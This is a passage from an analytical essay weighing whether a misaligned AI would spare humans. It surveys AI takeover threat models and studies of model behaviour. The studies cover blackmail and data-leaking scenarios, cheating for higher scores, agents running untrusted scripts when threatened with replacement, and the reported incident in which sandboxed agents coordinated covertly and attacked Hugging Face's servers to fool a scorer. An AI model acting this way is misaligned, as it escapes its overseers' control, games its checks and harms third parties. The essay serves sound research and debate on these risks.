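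Christiano asked him to imagine the aliens discussing the humans' arrival. One alien says the humans have no need to kill them and seem to care a little, so the humans might leave them a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure the humans will insist on a transformation about as bad as murder. Christiano thought ordinary people would notice that the aliens hated the proposed help and would try something else, since respect for others usually includes respect for their independence. He acknowledged that some utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total welfare, might do otherwise. Another commenter said anyone afraid of harming the aliens could leave them alone.

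Soares answered that the danger was usually subtler than people getting help they hated. Creatures can agree to each step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compared this to giving teenagers the power to commit themselves permanently to their current philosophies. The two men had moved some way from the original question, because a species that has made a series of foolish wishes is in a different position from one that has been destroyed for its atoms.

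Soares noticed this too. He said the conversation had made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI with the wrong goals would keep existing humans and change them to suit itself, and he now put the probability at one in a thousand or more. He still thought that concern for others' preferences "in some sense" was much easier to get than concern that leads to treating them well.

Oliver Habryka, another participant, doubted that even real concern would last. He expected the idea of respecting existing weak agents to break down as an AI understood the world better, much as people stopped wanting to please the gods of the sky when "god" no longer seemed to describe anything real. Christiano took this mainly as a prediction about what humans would value after long reflection, and he didn't believe they would abandon 99% of their kindness. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood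 Research, thought Habryka's view implied that humans, after reflection, would choose to let humanity go extinct, which he found implausible. However, Habryka could be wrong about people and still be right about AI, because a concept that survives reflection in humans may not survive in a mind that reflects differently.

### A narrow target

Yudkowsky and Soares developed these replies in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the 2025 supplement. They say that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. An AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time won't necessarily give people a fair share of the future. Even an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might choose the best possible day and repeat it forever. They use this example to show how one missing value can spoil the others, but they don't expect it to happen, since engineers who got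 that close could probably get the rest right.

They suppose for argument's sake that an AI picks up a wish for "free people getting what they want" as one of millions or billions of preferences. They first object that the other preferences would distort this one. People who love nature might still want to remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. They also object that the phrase has many meanings. An AI might satisfy people's spite as well as their love. It might hold humanity to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

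Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. Like the counting arguments about possible minds, they show that bad readings exist but not how likely each one is. Christiano's answer to Soares also applies to several of them. An AI that gives any weight to what people want could ask them and learn that they don't want to live in a worm paradise. Asking helps only if the AI cares about the people themselves and not just about a formula that mentions them, and it offers less protection against changes that people would agree to.

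According to the supplement, giving an AI some human values is different from giving it all of them at low strength. A commenter on a related post made a similar point about a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 and doesn't care about variety. The shopper will buy only peaches, instead of buying apples 1% of the time.

Suppose an AI has 100 units of energy to divide between making staples and helping people, and it gives helping people 1% of the total weight. If the value of each use grows in proportion to the energy spent on it, the AI will spend all 100 units on staples. If the value instead grows with the logarithm of the energy, so that each extra unit adds less than the last, it will spend exactly one unit on people. Christiano's description of kindness in terms of shares fits the second case. He defined kindness as what an agent would actually spend, so an agent like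 the shopper would not count as kind. The fruit example shows that we can't infer kindness in his sense from a faint preference.

In an intermediate case, people need only a small, fixed amount of resources. According to Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight, Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. An AI that valued humanity's survival at a billionth of everything the Sun could give it would let that sunlight reach Earth, even if it wanted unlimited staples, but an AI that valued it at a trillionth would not. This fits Christiano's remark that humans would not have to die if the AI's kindness was around a billionth, whereas at a trillionth it might only store copies of their minds.

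### Projection or induction

Christiano's inference resembles anthropomorphic optimism, since he starts from a pleasant human trait and concludes that a machine has some chance of sharing it. But he treats humanity as one result of a process that produces minds and asks how surprising a similar result would be from another process, rather than asking what he would do in the machine's place. This is ordinary induction from a small sample, and he also gives causes that might produce the trait in an AI.

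A single case can be quite informative. A traveller in Australia who finds that the first mammal she sees has a pouch should expect more pouches among the mammals there, but she has learned very little about the birds. The question for Christiano is whether an AI is more like another mammal or more like a bird. He can't answer that by studying humans more closely, because the answer depends on whether training resembles evolution in whatever respects made people kind, which are the respects in dispute.

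His conclusion was modest, and this objection doesn't refute it. He thought the pessimists' arguments could reduce the chance of slight kindness to about 50% or somewhat lower, but that a chance near zero "seems like a joke". Soares summarised the reasoning as starting from even odds, perhaps falling to 10% because of the particular history behind human kindness, and refusing to go as low as 0.1%. Starting at 50% based on one case is generous, and someone who thinks AI is too unlike humans for the comparison to hold could reasonably start much lower. But to go as low as 0.1%, they would need to be very sure of what training does, and a list of accidents in human history doesn't justify that confidence.

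Humans also enjoy seeing their enemies suffer, and one commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth part kindness would not also have a trillionth part cruelty. Christiano replied that he was discussing only whether an AI would be indifferent, and that it might well care about people in ways they would hate. Others doubted that humans were a reassuring example. People spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. One man in the discussion said he would spend much of his own money to end factory farming but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens.

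People who project human kindness onto an AI tend to leave these facts out. Including them, as reasoning from the human case requires, would lead us to expect an AI to give the weak some consideration but override it whenever another interest was strong enough.

### Why a little kindness might not save many people

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he did not think indifference was the main danger. He mentioned conflict and rapid industrialisation, either of which could kill people even if the AI cared about them somewhat and did not want them dead. Soares had given another reason in *But why would the AI kill us?*. People who had just built one superintelligence might build another, and the first might find it easier to kill them than to defend itself against the next one. An AI that was only slightly kind could decide that the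 risk of a rival outweighed its kindness.

Christiano objected to the pessimists' certainty partly because he thought it made them look unreasonable. In his view, a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone was about as alarming as a 95% chance, and a much better estimate. Soares said he wasn't sure he would go above 90%. He also considered adding a footnote to his claim that everyone would die, acknowledging that an AI might store people's minds and run them again later, though he didn't find this very comforting.

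Greenblatt returned to the question in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, where he expects a takeover by misaligned AI to kill a large fraction of people but thinks human extinction is unlikely. He thinks someone who expects such a takeover to kill 25% of people should now act in much the same way as someone who expects it to kill 90%.

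## Whether training on human text makes human restraint a fair expectation

Christiano's inference treats humans and AIs as the results of two separate processes. But today's language models are not independent of humans, because developers begin by training them to predict text that people wrote.

Yudkowsky's objection to anthropomorphism applies only to predictions about things whose causes differ from those of a human brain. A woman who expects her brother to mind missing a wedding because she would mind will often be right, since the same parents, town and species shaped them both. Bostrom similarly allowed that we could predict a digital copy of a human brain from human motives. A language model is much less like a person than such a copy would be, but it has more in common with people than a machine built only to calculate π. An optimist can therefore say that a model may show human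 restraint because it learned from the writing of people who showed it.

Whether training on human text makes human restraint a fair expectation depends on what a model learns from the text. It might learn only how people behave, or it might also acquire some of their motives.

### Learning values along with facts

Heylighen thinks that a model absorbs human standards from its training text. Asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it is far more likely to write "morally wrong" than "a type of motor sport", because writers nearly always condemn such killing. He expects the same filter to work on plans. If someone asks a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will consider machinery and materials. Even if it knew how to turn living tissue into paperclips, he says, it would not propose using people, because that step is so alien to what human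 writers consider sensible. In his account, each step in a plan has to be plausible by the standards the model learned, as well as serve the goal.

Carlsmith's November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a narrower claim. He compares training with natural selection, which Yudkowsky and Soares often use to show that a process can reward one thing and produce a desire for another. Selection rewarded our ancestors for spreading their genes, but it couldn't make them want to do so, because nobody had the concept until recently. It had to work through hunger, lust and other feelings that usually led to the same result. A language model meets human concepts such as honesty and harm during pre-training, so when developers later reward honest answers, the model already has a concept of honesty for the reward to attach to.

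A model can have a human concept without being motivated by it. Carlsmith mentions the old worry about a genie that knows what you meant by your wish and doesn't care. He claims only that human concepts are more likely to shape a model's motives if they are present early.

He also points out that researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can recognise, though he admits that these are the ones researchers are most likely to notice. He adds that fairly simple training has produced assistants that behave reasonably well on many requests unlike those in their training. He thinks pessimists tend to learn from the failures and ignore the successes. In a talk the following month, Carlsmith argued that someone who became more worried because of Sydney, the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, should become somewhat less worried each time a new chatbot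 does not behave like that. This is right, but each success should reassure people only a little, because a chatbot with nothing to gain from misbehaving is like the shop assistant in front of a working camera.

### The author and the character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a more detailed account of what models learn from text. In one of its examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. By training on a vast amount of text, it learns to portray many real people, fictional characters and machines, which the researchers call personas. Later training, including reinforcement learning, refines one of these personas, the helpful Assistant that users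 talk to.

Some researchers compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character. They say it may be a mistake to attribute human goals to the model as a whole, but it is reasonable to ask what the Assistant wants, just as a reader can ask what a character in a novel wants. They don't claim that the idea is new, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains.

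Their account also predicts how training in one situation affects behaviour in others, based on what sort of character would give the rewarded response. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, whereas a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. Similarly, developers who want a model to keep its instructions confidential could reward it for saying that it doesn't know them or for saying that it can't reveal them. Both answers keep the secret, but a character who gives the first is a liar, so rewarding it may make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

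Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the same idea against the pessimists in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. As he describes their argument, developers train a model on many different tasks, and gaining power helps with most of them, so the model learns to seek power in general and continues to do so in the real world. He replies that this treats a model as pursuing one narrow goal and working out all its methods from that goal. According to him, models inherit many humanlike motivations from pre-training, and later training mostly selects among them. Later training can also teach a model how to do a task, including which methods to avoid.

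Part of this reply does not apply to Yudkowsky's view, since he expects a trained AI to have something like a hundred wants. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, also objects that Amodei considers only modest gains in capability. Many pessimists accept that present models are fairly humanlike but expect trouble from systems much more capable than people.

### A better starting point than all possible minds

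If the persona account is roughly right, it gives a reason to weight some minds more heavily than others, which arguments about the space of possible minds do not. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 minds were restrained, training kept every mind that acted cooperatively, and the chance of real restraint afterwards was about 9%. Now suppose the 1,000 are characters from human writing, and 600 of them are restrained. If one in ten of the other 400 can pretend, training keeps the 600 and the 40 who pretend, so the chance of real restraint is about 94%.

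The figure of 600 is invented, and it may be a count of the wrong characters. Marks and colleagues say that one of the first things a model learns in later training is that the Assistant is an AI, so the model may draw on stories about AIs. Suppose only 200 of 1,000 AI characters are restrained, and half of the other 800 hide their aims, as villains in stories often do. Training then removes the 400 who don't hide their aims, and the chance of restraint drops to 200 in 600, or about 33%.

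Training on human text can make restraint much more likely than it would be in a mind picked at random from all possible minds. How much more likely depends on which parts of the text the model draws on, and nobody has measured that reliably.

### Predicting people and resembling them

A pessimist can answer that predicting someone doesn't require being like them. A specialist on flour beetles can predict that the beetles will eat their eggs without sharing the urge, and a con artist may understand trust better than the people who feel it. Similarly, a model could learn everything about kindness from human writing without being kind.

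This comparison is imperfect because the beetle specialist predicts what beetles will do without doing it, whereas a pre-trained model writes the Assistant's next line by predicting it. If the model predicts that a kind character would refuse to help with a poisoning, it writes the refusal. At this stage, there may be no further step at which a separate set of motives could intervene.

Marks and colleagues report that the internal patterns that represent flattery or secrecy in human characters also appear when the Assistant behaves in those ways, and that artificially strengthening such a pattern changes the Assistant's behaviour to match. This is some evidence that the model's understanding of people isn't entirely separate from whatever drives its own conduct. The researchers add that patterns left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than patterns that form later, so their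 methods could be missing the less human ones.

They also discuss a much less comforting possibility. Some people picture the model as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model has purposes of its own and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. We could then learn little about the model from even a thoroughly decent Assistant, since a cruel author can write a kind character. At the other extreme, the model is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no purposes at all. In that case, making the Assistant's intentions safe would nearly be enough to make the whole system safe.

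### What later training can do to the resemblance

Reinforcement learning may weaken the connection with human writing, because rewarding results favors steps that work, whether or not a human writer would have chosen them. Heylighen's filter keeps human flesh out of the paperclip plan by making it a very improbable suggestion, but reinforcement learning can make such a suggestion common if it earns more reward.

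Suppose a model cheats on a programming task in one attempt out of 1,000, because people seldom write about solving problems that way. Cheating always earns the reward, honest work earns it half the time, and each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it succeeds. The odds of cheating double each round, starting at 1 to 999. After ten rounds they are 1,024 to 999, so the model cheats about half the time. After fifteen rounds it cheats in about 97% of its attempts. Real training is much less tidy, and developers can penalise cheating they notice. But the example shows why a habit that is rare in human text can still become common if training rewards it.

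The persona account also predicts that if the Assistant learns to cheat when its instructions forbid it, the model may come to portray a character who breaks rules generally. The model would then have learned the association between cheating and other bad habits from human text.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant character is the only source of goal-directed behaviour in present assistants. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might produce another source, and the balance could change as developers do more of it. Carlsmith finds it plausible that present models have rather strange motives. In his talk he read a passage in which an OpenAI model, reasoning about whether to cheat on a test, kept repeating "they parted illusions". He wasn't sure how to interpret this, but it gave him some sense of an alien mind that might betray its users.

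How closely an AI resembles humans therefore depends on its later training as well as on its having learned from human text. A model with light training after pre-training may be close to its human sources, while one that has spent most of its training earning rewards on tasks that no human could do may be much further away. Training on human text is a better reason to expect restraint from the first kind of model than from the second, which is the kind pessimists fear most.

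### Villains in the text

Even where training on human text makes a model resemble people, the resemblance covers more than restraint. Heylighen assumes that writers usually describe conduct their readers would accept, and he thinks it highly unlikely that the training texts include criminal plans to murder, steal or overthrow an elected government. But he also says that history is full of wars, coups, poisonings and conspiracies. People have written a great deal about that history, and a model that predicts history books and crime novels has to represent the plotters as well as their victims. Writers mostly condemn the plotters, which may affect what a model recommends, but the model will still have learned how they think.

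The argument that models learn restraint from human text is hard to combine with the argument that AI has no ambition because it didn't evolve. If a model can acquire kindness by reading, it can acquire ambition too. Heylighen tries to avoid this problem by distinguishing the "acquired preferences" of a model from the "inherent values" of a living thing. He says that acquired preferences lack the persistence and force of inherent ones, so we need not fear that a model will want to dominate. But the ethical values he expects models to absorb are also acquired, so if acquired preferences are too weak to sustain a desire for power, they may be too weak to sustain restraint.

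Evolution gave people both aggression and restraint, people wrote about both, and the model learned from what they wrote. We should therefore expect some of each from the model, whereas we would have no reason to expect either from an AI that nothing human had shaped.

Marks and colleagues accept this consequence and expect dangerous behaviour in AI to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment. They see this as partly good news, because researchers already know what these traits look like and have many human examples for comparison. Because of the risk of resentment, they recommend treating the Assistant as if its interests matter, whether or not they do. They argue that if the Assistant believes people have made it work without its consent, the model may portray it as bitter and have it sabotage its developer.

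On the persona account, an AI could be resentful just by having learned how resentful people behave and casting the Assistant as one of them. It wouldn't need the neural circuitry of vengefulness that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine to lack. Expecting resentment would then be no more anthropomorphic than expecting kindness.

Stories about AI are a particular problem because many of the best-known fictional AIs are murderous. In one demonstration, researchers wrote the start of a thought for Claude Opus 4 about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips. The researchers find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded such a goal, and conclude that the model took it from writing about AI takeovers. Heylighen had allowed for this exception when he said that nothing in a model's training would suggest turning people into paperclips,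 except perhaps commentaries on Bostrom's example.

Amodei lists other ways training on human text could go wrong. A model might take its expectations about itself from science fiction in which AIs rebel, or carry a moral argument to an extreme and decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals. It might also have a power-hungry personality, like people who enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than whatever the mastermind is after. This last possibility could lead to power-seeking without instrumental convergence. Amodei thinks disaster is neither inevitable nor probable from first principles, but he considers it a real risk.

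As a remedy, he and the researchers propose choosing the character deliberately. Anthropic describes the kind of AI it wants Claude to be in a long document it calls a constitution, and trains the model to live up to it. Marks and colleagues also suggest adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and others, which found that more descriptions of well-behaved AIs in pre-training led to better behaviour in the finished assistant, and more descriptions of badly behaved ones led to worse behaviour.

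Boudry's comparison with breeding applies here too, though the stock is much more varied. Human text makes it likely that restrained characters are available, but developers still have to select them. Anthropic's staff have an obvious interest in believing they can choose well. Amodei himself warns that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, so developers could select a character who only seems restrained.

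### Whether a safe AI has to be humanlike

Carlsmith's second argument would hold even if models turned out to be quite alien. He takes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue that training will give AIs a complicated mix of strange drives, that the world such AIs would like best would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent one could take over and create that world. He thinks that argument shows only that we shouldn't build a particular kind of AI.

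Yudkowsky calls that kind a "sovereign" AI. It would want exactly what humanity would want after enough reflection, so people could let it shape the whole future without any power to correct it. Its values would need to be almost perfect, because it would search all possible futures for the one that scored highest, and a single missing value could spoil the result, as in the example of the endlessly repeated day. Carlsmith largely accepts this. He adds that even a sovereign with perfect values would take over the world, though it would then do good things with it.

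He would rather build AIs that follow instructions safely and don't resist shutdown or retraining, let alone seize power. Such an AI could still refuse an immoral order. In his talk he compared it to a conscientious objector, who won't take part but doesn't sabotage the people who gave the order. Many developers already have this aim, and he understands Yudkowsky and Soares to agree that it is the better target for now, though they expect the attempt to fail.

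An AI of this sort can tolerate more errors in its motives because of how it would use them. Carlsmith compares two tasks that involve cats. Picking out the photographs that contain cats needs only a roughly correct idea of a cat. Producing the most catlike image possible needs a much more accurate one, because any oddity in the idea will shape the result. He thinks that refusing to go rogue is more like sorting photographs. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible.

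He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI may behave strangely if it meets one of those cases, but a catastrophe would also require the difference to lead it to seek power. Suppose an AI has ten million chances to misbehave and follows its instructions in 99.99% of them. That leaves 1,000 failures. If 1% of those involve some attempt to gain power, ten are dangerous, and if none do, all 1,000 are merely odd.

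Image classifiers can be reliable enough for ordinary use even though they work in ways alien to humans. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, although any person would still see a gorilla. Yet the same classifier may do very well on ordinary photographs it never saw in training. Carlsmith says an AI that could destroy the world would have to meet a radically higher standard, and that its strangeness makes it harder to predict where it will fail. But he thinks researchers can study the question directly by training models on some kinds of situations and testing them on others.

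This form of optimism does not depend on human restraint, and in one respect it requires the AI to differ from people. Carlsmith observes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, so an AI with entirely human motives might well resist shutdown and retraining. Marks and colleagues similarly note that few fictional characters are comfortable with being switched off. The counter-charge therefore misses Carlsmith's second argument. He expects developers to be able to train a dependable refusal whether or not the AI is like a good person, and a pessimist has to explain why they can't.

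### What could defeat the refusal

Carlsmith grants that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and that these will have a reason to seek power. He argues that whether such an AI goes rogue depends on how satisfied it is with the best permitted option, how much it wants the power, how much it fears failing, and how averse it is to the methods it would have to use.

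Suppose an AI values the best permitted option at 10, successful takeover at 12 and a failed attempt at −50. Breaking its rules also makes an attempt worth less to it, whether or not the attempt succeeds. It will try to take over only if the attempt is worth more than 10.

| Chance of success | Breaking the rules costs 1 | Breaking the rules costs 3 | The rules don't cover the method |
|---|---|---|---|
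| 90% | 4.8 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 10.4 | 8.4 | 11.4 |
| 100% | 11 | 9 | 12 |

At a 90% chance of success, fear of failure is enough to stop the AI in every case. As its chances improve, that fear matters less, and only a strong enough aversion to breaking the rules holds it back. This aversion is the AI's equivalent of restraint towards someone who can't retaliate. Making it very strong also has a drawback, since an AI obsessed with never telling a lie might be useless for anything else.

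The last column shows the difficulty Carlsmith considers most central. An AI that won't lie may find a way to take control without technically lying, and if its makers block that method, it may find another. An AI with thousands of possible routes to power is likely to find some that its makers didn't think to forbid. He notes that this applies equally to an AI with ideal human scruples, so making an AI more humanlike would not remove the problem. An AI with an aversion might also build another AI that lacks it, as Yudkowsky's lazy person creates hard-working genies.

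Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence would constantly face situations very unlike those in its training, because it would have so many more options. Carlsmith calls this plausible but avoidable. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it riskier work. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real tasks, so that the AI couldn't tell which ones they were checking. Both proposals take time and computing power, and competing companies have a reason to use less of both.

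His hopes are mainly for AIs of intermediate ability, which people can still partly constrain. He thinks that if a few copies of such an AI went rogue, most of the others could help deal with them. But Amodei notes that many AI systems may come from a few underlying models and share training methods, so they might fail together.

Carlsmith calls it "extremely scary" to rely on superintelligent AIs with strange motives, and wants researchers to use earlier systems to find a better method before anyone builds such AIs. He is also very worried about schemers, AIs that deliberately mislead their testers. The comparison with cat photographs holds only if an AI that refuses to go rogue in testing is not doing this. An image classifier has no reason to sort the test pictures correctly and later ones wrongly, but an AI that wanted power would have a reason to behave well in testing and go rogue afterward.

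## How present AI systems behave when restraint is tested

A model that inherited human restraint should sometimes leave something alone even when taking it would help. A model that inherited human vices should sometimes be greedy or spiteful when this does nothing for its task. A model that simply pursues a goal should take whatever helps and mostly leave the rest alone. Researchers have looked for these patterns in games, simulated communities and invented emergencies, and in 2026 AI agents also broke rules on the real internet.

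### Games with imaginary money

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave each of several models 100 trials of the prisoner's dilemma and of a public-goods game. In the second game, four players each keep their points or contribute them to a fund, which the experimenters double and divide equally among all four. If each player starts with 100 points and all contribute, each ends with 200. If one keeps the points while the others contribute, that player ends with 250 and the others with 150. As in a single prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do.

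The study compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public-goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
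| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |

Prompting GPT-4o to work through five or six steps before choosing also cut its cooperation by about 60%. The paper's title comes from research by David Rand and colleagues, who found that people who decided quickly in a public-goods game were more likely to cooperate. They concluded that reflection can suppress a generous impulse, though other researchers dispute this. If models behave the same way, they may have inherited from people both the generous impulse and the tendency to suppress it on reflection.

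But Claude's behavior hardly changed when it reasoned, and DeepSeek-V3 was selfish in the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning at all, so how a developer trained a model seems to matter at least as much as whether it reasons. The points are also imaginary, so a model gives up nothing by being generous, and 95 cooperative choices in 100 are weak evidence of kindness. A score of 16 in 100 is not strong evidence of greed either, because a model may treat the game as an economics problem in which the right answer is the one that scores most points. In one trial, GPT-4o's last reasoning step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

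The reasoning models were not spiteful either. In some of the other games, players could pay to punish someone who had treated a third player unfairly. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. Li and Shirado describe o1 as withdrawing from both helping and punishing, which fits the pursuit of a goal better than inherited vice.

Groups of four also played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o then gave less as the rounds went on, and groups with two of each ended up cooperating less than half the time.

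### A comparison with people

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted an experiment that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues had run with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player joined one of two groups and then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to that group's fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared out. In one of the groups, members could spend further tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment.

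People contributed an average of 18.3 tokens. Copies of Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model from Meta, averaged 18.7, DeepSeek-V3 14.3 and GPT-4o 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 and gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its choices. To explain one of these choices, it wrote that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

Llama gave as much as people did, but kept the group together mostly through rewards. People handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas Llama gave about one punishment for every 17 rewards, and none of the models punished more often than it rewarded. The hunter-gatherers Boehm describes restrain would-be chiefs by punishing them. A group that only hands out rewards may be unable to do much to restrain a member who doesn't need them. Llama's explanation for giving everything also mentioned its own payoff and the chance that other players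 would reward it.

OpenAI's o3-mini paid in 9.3 tokens on its lowest reasoning setting, 11.1 on the middle one and 12.6 on the highest, so these results don't show that reasoning always makes a model selfish. The 12.6 figure comes from a single run, in which each player earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if they had all paid in nothing and punished nobody.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may play differently.

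### Sharing a lake

Repeated games can also test whether agents limit their use of a resource that would otherwise run out. In GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), five copies of a model share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each simulation covers 12 months, and the agents alternate between harvesting and discussion. If they take too much, the resource collapses.

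In the 2024 experiments, all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents that couldn't talk to one another overused it by 22%. The failures seem to have come more from poor foresight than from greed. Prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount made the resource last four months longer. An agent that already understood this and didn't care would have had no reason to change. The early failures are therefore poor evidence for human greed in models, or for any of the other expectations.

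A September 2026 version lets the agents write their own rules, including fines for overfishing, transfers between members and expulsion from the group. According to *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), this raised the share of runs in which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant. The advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five. The agents could organise restraint that benefited everyone, but pessimists worry about a harder case, in which an AI's plans compete with people's needs.

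Every agent in GovSim has the same right to harvest, so none is in the position of the stronger player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, who loses nothing when cooperation ends. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) addresses this gap with SovSim, a simulation that gives one agent the formal right to take everything left in the pool. Its review of earlier work found no simulation with language models that had included such an agent. The paper also cites a comparison with 20 datasets of human behaviour, in which even the strongest models matched people only modestly.

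### Invented emergencies

Games offer little temptation, so researchers have written scenarios that offer more. *Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic study published in June 2025 by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, placed models in fictional companies. In one scenario a model could blackmail an executive, and in another it could send confidential files to a competitor. Some models did these things. The scenarios were highly artificial, since the researchers made the harmful act an obvious way out of the model's difficulty, and no real people were at risk. A model may have blackmailed the executive because this served its goal, which requires no human vice, or because it was continuing a story in which blackmail was the expected next scene, and so copying a vice from fiction.

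*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated both scenarios a year later to test whether a new prompting method would reduce the harm, but there was no clear harm to reduce. Every model refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or gave answers that were cut off by the length limit, apparently on the way to a refusal. The researchers had decided beforehand that such a result would mean the scenarios couldn't measure their method, and they called for harder, less public ones. Repeating the same scenarios can't show whether the newer models have become more restrained or their developers trained them on situations like those in the published study.

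AE Studio, an AI company, designed another test after the Hugging Face incident described below. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes nine coding agents that had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token, a kind of password. A forum with 24 other agents had the solution, but an agent could join only by handing over the token and running an untrusted script. In 181 trials, agents gave away the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On ordinary forums, the figures were 2% and 0%.

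The researchers told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of these, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of the others. An agent that cares only about the repair would take more risks on a last attempt, since it can't try again, so the higher rate may not come from anything like a human fear of losing one's job.

Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave away the token told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Human employees who had done the same might well have lied. The models seem to have learned to answer direct questions honestly but not to volunteer bad news. GPT-6.1 Sol, a more recent OpenAI model, refused every request from the forum in 50 trials, while cheaper models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash leaked the most.

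Models differ even more in how often they cheat for a higher score. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios. The cheating rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These models probably learned from much the same human writing, so the nearly eightyfold difference is more likely to come from later training than from that writing. This is good evidence that developers can reduce such cheating, at least in the situations Gray Swan tested.

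### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to reach a hidden piece of text. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation and without internet access. It later published an account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three outside researchers also spent six days at the company examining what happened. Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

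Many tasks had no legitimate solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another in a system that supplied software to all of them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. On 11 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its servers. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

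Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about an automated scorer, so that they could fool it. Cotra admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, before the investigation, she assumed they were trying to steal the answers. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check *how* they got the text and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer did no such check, and the agents could have submitted the text and passed, so by OpenAI's account the attack did not improve their scores.

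### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and sort the agents' reasons for joining. An agent could give several reasons. The last column adds the expectation that each reason fits best.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 | Goal pursuit |
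| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 | Goal pursuit |
| Credentials and shared infrastructure | 66 | Goal pursuit, through means useful for many ends |
| Exploring in the hope of finding something | 44 | Unclear |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 | Trained teamwork, or human deference |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 | Goal pursuit |
| Helping other agents | 21 | Trained teamwork, or human cooperation |

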